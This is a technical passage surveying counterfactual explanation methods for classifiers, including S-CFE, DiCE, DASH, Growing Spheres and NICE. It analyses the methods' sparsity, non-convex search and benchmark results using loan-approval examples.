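Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, used an elastic net and soft thresholding to explain neural networks. Their contrastive explanation method looks for pertinent negatives and pertinent positives, terms that come from medicine and criminology. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition to the input that would change its class. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that gets the same class by itself. For example, a cough, a cold and a fever (the pertinent positives) could mean flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills (the pertinent negatives) points to flu.

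Adding a pertinent negative to the factual input produces a counterfactual. To find one, Dhurandhar and colleagues solve

minimise c · loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where δ may only add something, such as brightness to a black pixel. The loss is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin κ. The last term discourages unrealistic inputs, using an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress and rebuild typical examples. For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that remains, and the loss is reversed so that the original class must win.

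They solve both problems with FISTA, a proximal method that speeds up its steps with momentum. They try nine values of c, starting at 0.1, and run 1,000 iterations for each. If the loss never reaches 0, they multiply c by 10. They set the weight on the ℓ1 term to 0.1, so the squared term is steeper than the ℓ1 term once a change exceeds 0.05. The method therefore removes very small changes but tends fairly strongly to spread larger ones over several features.

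In one experiment, a network sorted a large company's invoices into low, medium and high risk, and experts judged the explanations for 45 of them. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. LIME and LRP, two existing methods that highlight important features, scored 86.6% and 88.2% as substitutes for pertinent positives. Dhurandhar and colleagues had no good substitute for pertinent negatives, so there is no baseline for the 94.7%.

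One of these invoices shows a drawback for recourse. The network rated it as medium risk, and the pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on a list of forbidden parties. Had the vendor been on the list, the network would have rated the invoice as high risk. The method chose this change because its loss accepts any other class, and high risk was closer than low risk. This helps explain the rating, but it doesn't show a vendor how to get a low one.

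### S-CFE line by line

Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *S-CFE*, replace soft thresholding with a choice of proximal steps, including a hard cap. S-CFE stands for "Simple Counterfactual Explanations". The algorithm has ten lines. It starts at 0, and its projection sets unselected features to 0, so it is easiest to read x here as the change from the factual input:

1. Set x and a helper point z to 0.
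2. Define the smooth part h as the squared distance, plus γ times a classification loss, minus τ times an estimate of how common such inputs are in the target class.
3. Define g as β times the sparsity penalty within the permitted feature ranges and infinity outside them. In the capped version, g is 0 if at most m features change and all are within range, and infinity otherwise.
4. Repeat lines 5 to 8 a fixed number of times, which is 200 in the experiments.
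5. Calculate the gradient of h at z.
6. Take a step of size σ from z against the gradient.
7. Apply the proximal step for g, and call the result the new x.
8. Place z a little beyond the new x, in the direction in which x has just moved. This is the momentum.
9. End the loop.
10. Return the last x.

Suppose the running example has a cap of one feature and no density term. The classification loss is the shortfall of the score below 0, with weight γ = 10, and σ is 0.1. At x = 0 the slope of the distance is zero, so line 6 gives 0.1 × 10 × (3, 2, 1) = (3, 2, 1), which line 7 projects to (1, 0, 0), as above. The momentum factor is zero after the first step, so the next round starts from (1, 0, 0), and line 6 gives (3.8, 2, 1). The gains are now 6.6, 4 and 1, so the projection returns (1, 0, 0) again. The search is stuck at a score of −3, even though (0, 3, 0) is valid and within the limits.

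With γ = 20, the first proposal is (6, 4, 2) and the gains are 11, 15 and 4, so the projection immediately gives (0, 3, 0). Choosing good weights is therefore essential. Sadiku and colleagues try ten values of γ for each input and run a grid search over β and τ, both between 0.001 and 1,000. Even then, line 10 may return an invalid x, because the algorithm never checks the class of x.

### What the S-CFE experiments found

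Sadiku and colleagues tested the capped version on neural networks for three tasks: whether house values in an area of Boston exceed a threshold, the class of a wine, and which digit a handwritten image shows (the MNIST data). The rivals were the contrastive explanation method and a 2023 method by Songming Zhang and colleagues that uses ℓ1. The average numbers of changed features were:

| Data | S-CFE | Zhang and colleagues | Contrastive method |
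|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, 12 features | 2.00 | 6.86 | 2.99 |
| Wine, 13 features | 2.00 | 7.13 | 5.14 |
| MNIST, 784 pixels | 25 | 118 | not tested |

Every S-CFE counterfactual changed as many features as its cap allowed, so the S-CFE figures are the caps the researchers set, with a standard deviation of zero. This is expected because a cap does not reward changing fewer features than it allows, and the squared distance favours spreading the change. Even under such tight caps, all the counterfactuals were valid on Housing and Wine, and at least 99.1% were valid on MNIST. The contrastive method reached 94% validity on Housing and 92% on Wine, although Dhurandhar and colleagues had reported that all its pertinent negatives changed the class in their own tests.

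A second set of results keeps the rest of S-CFE the same and varies only the sparsity term. The ranges cover different ways of estimating density:

| Data | Cap | ℓp with p = ½ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2 | 2.8–4.0 | 5.8–6.9 |
| Wine | 2 | 5.4–6.8 | 6.7–7.1 |
| MNIST | 25 | 77–81 | 115–118 |

The method of Zhang and colleagues is one of the ℓ1 versions, so the difference between 2 and 6.86 on Housing is largely due to using a cap of two instead of an ℓ1 penalty. The smooth part of the objective contains the squared distance, so the ℓ1 column actually tests an elastic net, which tends to change more features than ℓ1 alone. Setting p to ½ helped a lot on Housing and MNIST but only slightly on Wine.

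The effect on proximity was mixed. On MNIST, S-CFE stayed closer to the factual input than Zhang and colleagues' method, with an average ℓ2 distance of 6.74 or 7.04 compared with 8.06. On Wine it was farther, at 3.31 to 4.04 compared with 3.21. The scale of these distances is unclear. Sadiku and colleagues say they scaled all continuous features from 0 to 1, but two such features can contribute at most √2 ≈ 1.41 to an ℓ2 distance. The distances are still useful for comparing methods on the same data.

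A separate test used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to compare S-CFE with a 2020 method by André Artelt and Barbara Hammer. With a cap of one changed feature, S-CFE changed exactly one, while the 2020 method changed an average of 1.13 on Housing and 1.37 on Wine. However, S-CFE's counterfactuals were farther away, with an average ℓ2 distance of 2.51 to 3.06 on Housing, against 1.61 for the 2020 method, and 2.09 to 2.15 on Wine, against 1.39. Sadiku and colleagues describe S-CFE's proximity as comparable or slightly better, which does not fit this test.

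For the linear test, the researchers first reduced each data set to eight principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original features. Changing one component usually means changing many or all of the original features, so someone who read the explanation in terms of room numbers, tax rates and pollution levels would not see a single change. The neural-network tests used the original features, so they are better evidence that the method produces short explanations.

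### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sadiku and colleagues, citing Li and Lin, state that the capped version converges to a critical point "under some mild conditions". At a critical point, the slopes of the objective give no direction in which to improve. Such a point may be the best solution, but it may also be a local minimum or a saddle point. In the worked example with γ = 10, the search got stuck at a local minimum where the objective is 1 + 10 × 3 = 31, compared with 9 at (0, 3, 0). So convergence does not guarantee the nearest counterfactual, or even a valid one.

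The theorem also requires a monitor, which the printed S-CFE algorithm lacks. Momentum can carry the helper point z to a place where the objective is much higher, and the next step may then make things worse. Li and Lin guard against this by also taking an ordinary proximal step from x, without momentum, in each round and keeping whichever result has the lower objective. They prove that, with this monitor, any point the search keeps returning to is critical. For the usual accelerated method without a monitor, they list convergence on non-convex problems as "Unclear".

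Li and Lin's proof also requires the slope of the smooth part to change at a limited rate. The hinge loss and the ReLU networks in the S-CFE experiments don't meet this condition because they have kinks where the slope jumps. S-CFE may still work well despite these gaps, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments. Adding the monitor should add little computing time. In Li and Lin's test on a problem with 20,958 variables, a version that calculated the extra step only when needed took 43 seconds, while one that calculated it every time took 133 seconds.

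### Choosing the features separately

Some methods choose the features and their values in separate steps. For gradient searches, *ElliCE* ranks features by importance, selects them greedily and blocks changes to the rest. In the running example, selecting features by weight would start with the first, which is insufficient alone, then add the second. The result would have two changes and miss (0, 3, 0). *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to build counterfactuals by changing one feature after another. The network learns to produce counterfactuals with higher rewards more often, and the reward can include sparsity.

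Another approach is to find a counterfactual with any method and then remove unnecessary changes. The removal step requires only the classifier's predictions. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls a counterfactual maximally sparse if restoring any one or more of its changed features to their original values would undo the change of class.

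In the paper's example, a counterfactual changes five features. It is valid as long as it changes feature 1 together with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. (The paper's formula swaps "and" and "or", but this version matches the answer given there.) Feature 5 is irrelevant. The two maximally sparse versions change features 1 and 2, and features 1, 3 and 4. A counterfactual is therefore "maximally sparse" if none of its changes is superfluous, even if another valid one changes fewer features.

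The MaxSparse algorithm restores one changed feature at a time to its original value and checks whether the counterfactual is still valid. If it is, the algorithm tries restoring another feature, and if not, it abandons that branch. It explores all the remaining branches and returns the valid counterfactual with the lowest objective value. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with every changed feature, so 23 changed features give more than eight million.

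MaxSparse can safely abandon a branch only if a set of changes that fails to flip the class never contains a smaller set that flips it. Suppose changing feature 1 alone flips the class, changing any two of features 1, 2 and 3 does not, and changing all three does. MaxSparse starts with all three changes, abandons every pair because it fails, and never tries feature 1 alone.

Albini and colleagues applied MaxSparse to counterfactuals taken from real records, using the 100 nearest neighbours of each person. They ranked features by how often the counterfactuals changed them, before and after pruning. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Many of the original changes were evidently differences between two people that had no effect on the prediction. A pruned counterfactual combines values from two people, and Albini and colleagues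 warn that it may be less plausible than the real record it came from.

*xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) is a Python library that prunes counterfactuals from any method. The user sets the maximum number of features that may change. The library pairs each factual input with a counterfactual, uses Shapley values (the averaging method behind SHAP) to estimate which changes matter most, and builds a new counterfactual from those changes.

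Zhu and You's abstract reports that pruning reduces the number of changed features by up to 50%. The highest figure in their results table is 45.3%, for a method that shifts a whole group of inputs at once, on the COMPAS criminal-justice data. Nine of the twelve figures are below 15%. For Wachter and colleagues' method, the reductions were 10.4% on German credit data and 13.8% on COMPAS. Zhu and You say that pruning preserves validity, but their table does not show how many counterfactuals remained valid.

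MaxSparse can only restore features to their original values. If it starts from (1, 1.5, 0) in the running example, restoring either feature leaves the score at −3, so it keeps both changes. To reach (0, 3, 0), it would have to restore the first feature and raise the second further, which requires a new search.

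## Non-convexity and gradient search

Methods that look for a counterfactual usually improve a candidate in small steps. If the problem is non-convex, as with the small island of approved applicants earlier, they can stop at a local minimum, which is better than any nearby candidate but worse than a counterfactual elsewhere.

The search usually uses gradient descent. The gradient gives the rate at which the objective changes with each feature. At each step, the search moves the features a little in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, then recalculates the gradient. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes most methods as gradient descent on some version of the penalised form. The search requires the gradient of the model's score, so the bank can run it but an applicant who sees only decisions cannot.

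### Sources of non-convexity

One source of non-convexity is the classifier's boundary. Suppose a bank refuses everyone inside a circle on the chart of income and balance, and approves everyone outside it. A straight line between approved applicants on opposite sides of the circle passes through refusals, so the approved region is not convex. The refused region is convex, so it is easy to find the refused point nearest to an approved applicant.

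Neural networks can have much more irregular decision boundaries. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which explains networks that classify graphs, warns that the target region may be "disjoint, vanishingly thin, or entirely absent near the input". The score can also be flat over a wide area, where the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) lists such plateaus and local minima as problems for image classifiers, and smooths the gradient to get past them. It notes that feature-importance methods typically avoid these problems.

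Terms that reward realistic inputs also introduce non-convexity. If a bank's past borrowers form two tight clusters, with incomes near $30,000 and $90,000, then an income of $60,000 is rare even though it lies halfway between two common ones. A penalty on rare inputs therefore has a separate minimum in each cluster. *FCx* (2026) generates counterfactuals with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce data like its training examples. Training this network is a non-convex problem, so the paper claims convergence only to local optima. The loss falls sharply in the first 5 to 10 passes through the data and then levels off, but this does not rule out a better solution.

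Counting changed features also makes the problem non-convex. The changes (2, 0) and (0, 2) each alter one feature, but their midpoint, (1, 1), alters two. Categorical features are also hard to handle because no valid record lies halfway between, for example, renting and owning. Wachter and colleagues ran a separate search for each value of race, which is practical for one yes/no feature, but five features with four options each would need 4⁵ = 1,024 searches.

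### A search that goes the wrong way

Suppose our applicant can change only the length of the loan she asks for. Let x be the change in years, so x = 0 is her original request. The bank approves if she shortens the loan by at least one year, which reduces the bank's risk, or extends it by at least three, which reduces her monthly payments. The bank's score is the larger of x − 3 and −7x − 7, and approval requires a score of at least 0.

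We can search with the simple hinge objective from earlier, which adds the distance |x| to λ times the shortfall of the score below 0. With λ = 2 it takes these values:

| Change in years | Score | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.9 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| −0.5 | −3.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | −3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

At 0 the score rises to the right. Each extra year lowers the objective by 1, so gradient descent moves right and stops at 3. To reach −1, it would first have to increase the objective from 6 to 7.5. The applicant learns that she could extend the loan by three years, when shortening it by one year would have been enough.

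*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls the true nearest counterfactual "strong" and any nearby point with a different label "weak", and says that practical algorithms only search locally for weak ones. From a strong counterfactual at distance 1, the applicant also learns that no smaller change in either direction would work. If the bank presented the weak one at 3 as the nearest, she would wrongly conclude that shortening the loan by one or two years would not work.

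### Random restarts

Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the result with the lowest objective. In the example, with λ fixed at 2, every start below −0.5 leads to −1 and every start above it leads to 3. If ten starting points are drawn uniformly at random between −5 and 5, each has a 45% chance of leading to −1, and the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.25%.

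The odds can be far worse with more features. If the starting points that lead to the nearest counterfactual cover half the range of each of 20 features, they make up about a millionth of all possible starting points.

Raising the weight λ gradually can also make restarts fail. When λ is below 1/7, the distance term outweighs the loss everywhere, so the search returns to 0 from any starting point. As λ rises, the search stays at 0 until λ passes 1, and then it moves right to 3. If each round runs until it converges, every restart gives the same wrong answer. Starting with a larger λ would help here, but the user does not know in advance how large it must be.

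When restarts reach different minima, Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the results as alternative explanations. Our applicant could then choose between a loan one year shorter and a loan three years longer. She might well prefer the longer loan, since the shorter one requires higher monthly payments. However, the method doesn't ensure that restarts reach different minima, so she may receive the same suggestion several times.

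Adding random noise takes less computation than restarting the search from scratch. *Beyond Edge Deletion* adds a little noise at the beginning, because plain gradient descent tends to get stuck close to the original graph. Sanderson and colleagues instead add it after the search has converged on a poor result, then continue the search. They tested this on credit approval, obesity and fetal health data, and averaged five measures on which 1 is best: proximity, sparsity, plausibility, diversity and the model's confidence in the target class. The noise raised the average from 0.73 to 0.81 on credit approval, from 0.68 to 0.78 on obesity and from 0.64 to 0.73 on fetal health. All five measures improved on all three data sets. The gains may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings, including the amount of noise, on the same test data. The experiment also has no certified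 optimum for comparison, so it is unclear how close the improved minima are to the best possible solution.

### Why a low objective does not prove validity

Ranking the candidates in the table above by their objective can put an invalid counterfactual ahead of a valid one. Shortening the loan by 0.9 years gives an objective of 2.3, which is lower than the 3 for extending it by three years, but the bank would refuse the shorter loan and approve the longer one. A search that ran out of time at −0.9 would therefore appear to have done better than one that had found a valid counterfactual.

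Running the search for longer does not always solve the problem, because if λ is too small, the unchanged application has the lowest objective value, as in the earlier examples. A program should therefore submit each candidate to the classifier and discard any that are refused before comparing distances.

### Diverse sets with DiCE

Instead of hoping that separate searches end in different places, DiCE searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for differing. For k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ, Mothilal and colleagues minimise

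average loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

The loss is a hinge loss that penalises counterfactuals for missing the target class. K is a k × k matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(K), measures how different the counterfactuals are from one another.

For two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D = 1 and 0.96 if D = 4, so most of the reward comes from the first unit of distance. With three or more counterfactuals, the determinant is 0 if any two are identical, however different the others are.

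The default weights are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. In the loan example, if we measure distance in years, the pair (−1, 3) has an objective of 0.5 × 2 − 0.96 = 0.04. The pair (−1, −2) has a slightly lower objective, 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.75 = 0, and is the best valid pair. Its two suggestions are to shorten the loan by one year or by two, which gives the applicant little choice. The determinant rewards distance between the suggestions, so a user who wants different kinds of suggestion may have to ask for more of them or raise λ₂.

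The diversity term, a determinant, makes the problem non-convex even when the classifier is linear. Swapping the two counterfactuals in a pair leaves the objective unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped pairs puts both counterfactuals at the same point, where the determinant is 0. DiCE starts from random points and runs Adam for at most 5,000 steps. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that some counterfactuals may still miss the target class.

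DiCE relaxes categorical features during the search, letting each column of a one-hot group take any value between 0 and 1. A heavy penalty keeps the group's sum close to 1. DiCE then picks the option with the largest value, so 0.55 for renting and 0.45 for owning becomes "rents". This rounding may change the prediction, so the rounded record needs another check.

Mothilal and colleagues left sparsity out of the objective because it is non-convex, and added a clean-up step instead. This step takes continuous features that changed only slightly and restores their original values one at a time, stopping before the predicted class would change. A change is small if it is below a threshold based on how much the feature varies in the data.

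Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with random restarts on small neural networks for four data sets, counting only valid, distinct counterfactuals. DiCE produced nearly 100% of the counterfactuals requested on all four, for sets of up to ten. Restarts did as well on data from the lender LendingClub, but on the COMPAS criminal-justice data most of the ten counterfactuals they returned were duplicates or invalid. Mothilal and colleagues think COMPAS is harder because it has only one continuous feature. DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the factual input than those from restarts, as expected from a method that spreads them out.

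Diverse counterfactuals can still be useless as advice. In one DiCE example, the model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education would earn at most $50,000. One counterfactual changed her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another made her 34 and self-employed, with a doctorate. DiCE can hold features such as sex constant, but only if a user specifies them.

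### How DASH searches

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) combines gradient steps with larger jumps. It works on ReLU networks, whose score is made of linear pieces, so the slope is constant within each piece and changes abruptly at the borders. DASH keeps a beam of up to 16 promising invalid candidates and improves them for up to ten rounds. It also stores the nearest valid counterfactual found so far.

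DASH begins each round by changing one feature at a time. It uses the network's weights to calculate an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of each feature. Suppose this limit is 7 in the loan example, where the applicant's score must rise by 3. No change smaller than 3/7, or about 0.43 years, can then be enough. DASH tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times this change in both directions, as well as both ends of the permitted range. The move to −1.71 is valid, so DASH has already found a better counterfactual than gradient descent did. For a categorical feature, it tries every permitted option.

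DASH then uses gradients to change several features together. At each selected candidate, it extrapolates the score in a straight line to calculate where it would reach the boundary. As in the earlier example with weights (3, 2, 1), the direction of the step depends on the distance measure. The step changes only the steepest feature for ℓ1, all features in proportion to their slopes for ℓ2, and all features equally for ℓ∞. If the whole step stays within one linear piece, it lands exactly on the boundary. DASH also tries shorter and longer steps, and steps that change only the few steepest features.

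In the loan example, the slope at 0 points to 3, the same mistake as before. But the single-feature moves also included −0.86, where the score is −1 and the slope is −7. Following that slope for another 1/7 of a year leads to −1, the nearest counterfactual.

DASH takes some of these steps from the factual input instead of the candidate, while still using the candidate's slope. This keeps detours in the search from adding to the final distance. In a test on 900 cases, removing these steps reduced the share of counterfactuals within 5% of the best known distance from 95.6% to 90.1%. Including them took about 2% more time.

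DASH chooses the next beam by estimating how far each invalid candidate will have travelled when it reaches the boundary. Moving to −0.86 raised the score by 2, so at that rate the remaining 1 should take another 0.43 years, for a total of 1.29. Moving to +0.86 raised the score by only 0.86, for an estimated total of 3, so the candidate at −0.86 ranks higher. A candidate that lowers the score ranks very low, so DASH depends on its larger jumps to cross a dip like the one at −0.5.

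Before evaluating any candidate, DASH moves each continuous feature back inside its permitted interval and discards forbidden categories. This enforces the limits on individual features, but the current version cannot enforce rules that link several features, such as a limit on the sum of two debts.

The last step is bisection. DASH keeps the categories of its best counterfactual fixed and tests the point halfway between the counterfactual's continuous values and the original ones. If that point is valid, it becomes the new best. Otherwise, the search continues in the half nearer the old best. Starting from −1.71, up to 20 such steps would narrow the answer to almost exactly −1. DASH accepts the result only if it is closer to the original input and still valid.

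### The comparison on 9,000 cases

Pal and colleagues compared DASH with nine other heuristics on two credit datasets (HELOC and Give Me Some Credit), the Adult income data and COMPAS. They trained networks with 2 to 32 layers, three times each, and selected 50 inputs for each network. Searching under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances gave 9,000 cases. For each case, they compared every method's result with the shortest valid distance any of the ten found.

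The closest rival was PGD-bisect, which adapts a standard attack on image classifiers. It follows the gradient within a fixed distance of the factual input, from ten starting points. If it finds the target class, it tries a smaller distance, and otherwise a larger one. FAB, FMN and DeepFool are also gradient-based attacks. These were the results for the gradient methods:

| Method | Valid | Within 5% of best | Less than twice the best | Median time |
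|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 99.1% | 0.061 s |
| PGD-bisect | 93.6% | 41.1% | 56.1% | 0.298 s |
| Wachter and colleagues | 93.0% | 37.5% | 62.8% | 1.583 s |
| FAB | 33.1% | 32.1% | 33.1% | 0.014 s |
| FMN | 45.9% | 30.7% | 32.1% | 0.156 s |
| DiCE | 94.5% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 0.001 s |
| DeepFool | 10.8% | 5.2% | 10.7% | under 0.001 s |

NICE and Growing Spheres, which use only the model's outputs, came within 5% of the best in 14.6% and 8.0% of cases.

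DiCE was very fast and its counterfactuals were usually valid, but their distances were rarely close to the best. One likely reason is that its hinge loss pushes a counterfactual some way past the boundary. A result less than twice as far as the best may be good enough for someone who wants a rough suggestion immediately.

The weakness of Wachter and colleagues' method is instead that it can change many more features than needed. On HELOC, with eight-layer networks and the ℓ1 distance, its median counterfactual was only 11% farther away than DASH's, but it changed 20 of the 23 features, compared with two for DASH.

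DASH's lead depends heavily on the data set. Pal and colleagues also compared the methods on each of the 60 combinations of data set, distance and number of layers. DASH beat its strongest rival in 36, tied in three and lost in 21. It won every combination on COMPAS, and every one on Adult under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. All 21 losses were on HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, the two data sets without categorical features. The way DASH handles categories therefore probably explains much of its strong overall result.

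Pal and colleagues reimplemented all the rival methods and adapted some of them to distances the originals did not use. Better settings might narrow the gap. They discuss S-CFE but did not test it, so the comparison does not show how DASH performs against it.

### Cases with a certified optimum

The best distance found by ten heuristics may still be poor if all ten miss a closer counterfactual. Pal and colleagues therefore ran exact solvers on the networks with two, four and eight layers, with a limit of 60 seconds per case. The solvers certified an optimum in 3,448 of 5,400 cases.

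DASH returned a valid counterfactual in all 3,448 cases, and in 82.7% of them its distance was within 1% of the optimum. The distance was within 5% of the optimum in 99.0% of cases under ℓ1, 95.9% under ℓ2 and 92.3% under ℓ∞. At worst, the counterfactual was about 15% farther than the optimum under ℓ1 and about 16% farther under ℓ2.

Under ℓ1, the method of Wachter and colleagues came within 5% of the optimal distance in 76.8% of these cases. Its median result matched the optimum, but its worst was 87 times as far away. Some optimal distances were tiny, which inflates such ratios. Still, local minima would produce this pattern, with the search usually doing well but occasionally settling on a much more distant counterfactual.

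These cases are easier than average, because the solvers finished more often on small networks. Under ℓ1, they certified 94.5% of the cases with two layers and 31.5% of those with eight. The networks with 16 and 32 layers have no certified optima, so we don't know how far DASH was from the nearest counterfactual.

### Where the rivals did better

PBMC3k is a data set on gene activity in blood cells, with 50 features, all continuous. The task was to make a network classify a cell as a monocyte, a type of white blood cell, by changing the activity of 16 marker genes in permitted directions. At least two of the monocyte markers also had to rise by a minimum amount. Because this rule links several features, Pal and colleagues applied the same repair step to every method's output.

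Under ℓ1, DASH came within 5% of the best distance in 70.7% of cases on a CPU and 72.0% on a GPU, compared with 28.7% for the next best method. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, PGD-bisect met this threshold in every case. DASH met it in 69.3% of cases on a CPU and 76.0% on a GPU under ℓ2, and in 76.0% and 87.3% under ℓ∞.

DASH did even worse on images. When the task was to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 by changing any of 784 pixels, FAB came within 5% of the best result in at least 97% of cases under every distance, while DASH did so in only 45% to 61%. Under ℓ1, DASH also took a median of 62 seconds, compared with 0.17 for FAB. Pal and colleagues suggest that a different balance between single-feature and gradient moves might help with continuous data. For now, PGD-bisect or FAB is probably worth trying as well when all features are continuous and the limits are simple.

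### Failures of distance, constraints and validity

A low score in this benchmark can have several causes, which need different remedies. PGD-bisect failed mostly because its counterfactuals were too far from the input. It returned valid counterfactuals in 93.6% of the tabular cases, but more than half of those were over 5% farther away than the best. Users could run more restarts or start another search from its result.

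FAB and DeepFool failed mainly because their results broke the constraints. They changed the class in at least 90% of cases on every tabular data set, but on Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit only 1.5% to 29.6% of their results stayed within the limits on what could change, which Pal and colleagues had not given to either method. FAB often did very well when its results were within those limits. Under ℓ1, FAB and DASH both returned valid counterfactuals in 1,518 cases. FAB's was closer in 315 of them, DASH's was closer in 149, and the rest were tied. FAB's low overall score is therefore due more to the missing constraints than to a poor search.

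FMN failed to find a counterfactual more often than DASH. Under ℓ2, it found none in the 750 Adult cases, while DASH found one in every case. DASH had no valid result in about 50 of the 9,000 cases. The exact solvers proved that in 12 of these no permitted input would change the class. A counterfactual may exist in the others, but DASH returns "none" whether or not one exists.

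## Search using only the model's outputs

An applicant who sees only the bank's decisions cannot use gradient methods. The bank may not be able to either if its model is a random forest, because the score is constant within each box of the chart and jumps at the edges. Both can instead submit altered records and see how the model's output changes. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries matters when the model is slow or, as *ACE* points out, when the company that owns it charges for each one.

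### Growing Spheres

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduces Growing Spheres, a search that needs only the factual input and the model's predicted classes, not its scores or training data. The search aims to minimise the straight-line distance plus a penalty for each changed feature, but it handles these two parts one after the other.

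The program begins by testing random points in a small ball around the factual input. If the classifier assigns any of them the target class, the ball may be too large to show where the boundary is closest, so the program halves the radius and tests again. Once none of the sampled points in the ball gets the target class, the program tests thin shells farther and farther out until it finds a point that does. Laugel and colleagues tested 10,000 points per ball or shell.

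The second stage reduces the number of changed features. The program takes the feature with the smallest change, restores its original value, and checks the class. It continues with the next smallest change until the class flips back, then returns the last valid version.

Suppose the first stage of Growing Spheres returns the change (1.4, 0.9, 0.3) for the linear classifier with weights (3, 2, 1) and a score of −6. This change adds 6.3 to the score. Undoing the third feature's change leaves a gain of 6, which is still enough. Undoing the second as well leaves 4.2, which is too little, so Growing Spheres stops and returns (1.4, 0.9, 0). It misses (2, 0, 0), which changes only one feature, because it can undo changes but cannot enlarge them. MaxSparse cannot enlarge them either, but it explores every valid branch instead of stopping at the first failure.

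In one experiment, a random forest used 58 features to predict whether a news article would get more than 1,400 shares. For 80% of the 11,893 test articles, the counterfactual changed nine features or fewer, and it never changed more than 17. The forest would have classified one article as popular if the least popular article it referred to had 2,016 more shares and its keywords scored 913 higher on a measure of popularity.

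Random sampling becomes much less effective as the number of features grows. With two features and a straight boundary, a third of the points twice as far from the input as the boundary lie beyond it. With the 784 pixels of a small image, only about one point in 100 million does, even at five times the boundary's distance. The first valid point found may therefore be much farther from the input than necessary. The second stage can remove some of the excess distance, and on handwritten digits it left at most 62 changed pixels.

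The original version of Growing Spheres cannot hold features fixed, and it treats every feature as a number. *ACE* tested it on tic-tac-toe positions, which have nine categorical features. For one position, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual in 11 of 100 runs, averaging about 890,000 queries per run. For another, it found none after a million queries per run.

### Copying values from a neighbour

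A bank can do better because it has records of people the model approves. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) first finds the training example nearest to the factual input among those the model correctly assigns to the target class. It then copies this neighbour's values into the factual input one at a time. In each round it tries every remaining value, keeps the one with the highest reward, and stops if the predicted class has changed.

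Suppose our applicant is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. Her nearest approved neighbour is 35, earns $58,000 and has $12,000. For approval, twice the income plus three times the balance must reach $142,000, and the applicant's total is $112,000. Copying the neighbour's age has no effect, copying the income raises the total to $128,000, and copying the balance raises it to $136,000. The version of NICE that aims for sparsity picks the change that raises the score most, so it copies the balance first. In the second round, copying the income as well brings the total to $152,000, and she is approved.

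This takes only five queries. However, NICE cannot return a balance of $14,000, which would have been enough by itself, because the neighbour's balance is $12,000. This restriction may help explain why NICE rarely came within 5% of the best distance in the DASH comparison.

In return, NICE always finds a counterfactual if the training data contain a suitable neighbour, because in the worst case it copies every value and reproduces the neighbour's record. If the two records differ in m features, the search takes at most m(m + 1)/2 queries, or 210 for 20 features, once the bank has the predictions for its training data. If copying a single value is enough, the sparsity version finds it in the first round. It may miss the best pair of values to copy, because it never undoes its first copy.

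Of two other versions, one divides the gain in score by the added distance, and the other favours changes that make the record look more like the training data. A fourth skips the copying and returns the neighbour unchanged. That record is realistic, but it belongs to a real customer, so a bank should be cautious about showing it to anyone else.

Brughmans and colleagues compared NICE with six other methods on 40 data sets, using 200 inputs from each. These are some of the averages:

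| Method | Found, neural network | Found, random forest | Time, neural network | Time, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, sparsity version | 100% | 100% | 0.015 s | 0.57 s |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 72.0% | 0.046 s | 1.5 s |
| DiCE without gradients | 70.1% | 63.3% | 131 s | 2,017 s |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 39.4% | 1.6 s | 6.5 s |

GeCo uses a genetic search, and SEDC replaces each value with the feature's average or most common value. DiCE took about a millisecond with gradients in the DASH comparison, but without gradients it took more than half an hour to explain each random-forest prediction.

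The sparsity version of NICE also had the best average rank for sparsity among the ten methods and variants. But Brughmans and colleagues gave a method the worst rank whenever it found no counterfactual, so NICE's lead partly reflects its perfect success rate.

### Genetic search with four objectives

NICE asks the user to choose between sparsity, proximity and realism in advance. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, instead look for a range of compromises. Their method, MOC, minimises four quantities separately:

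- the gap between the predicted probability and the target range
- the average change per feature, with numerical changes divided by the feature's range
- the number of changed features
- the distance to the nearest training example

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. MOC searches for candidates that no other candidate dominates.

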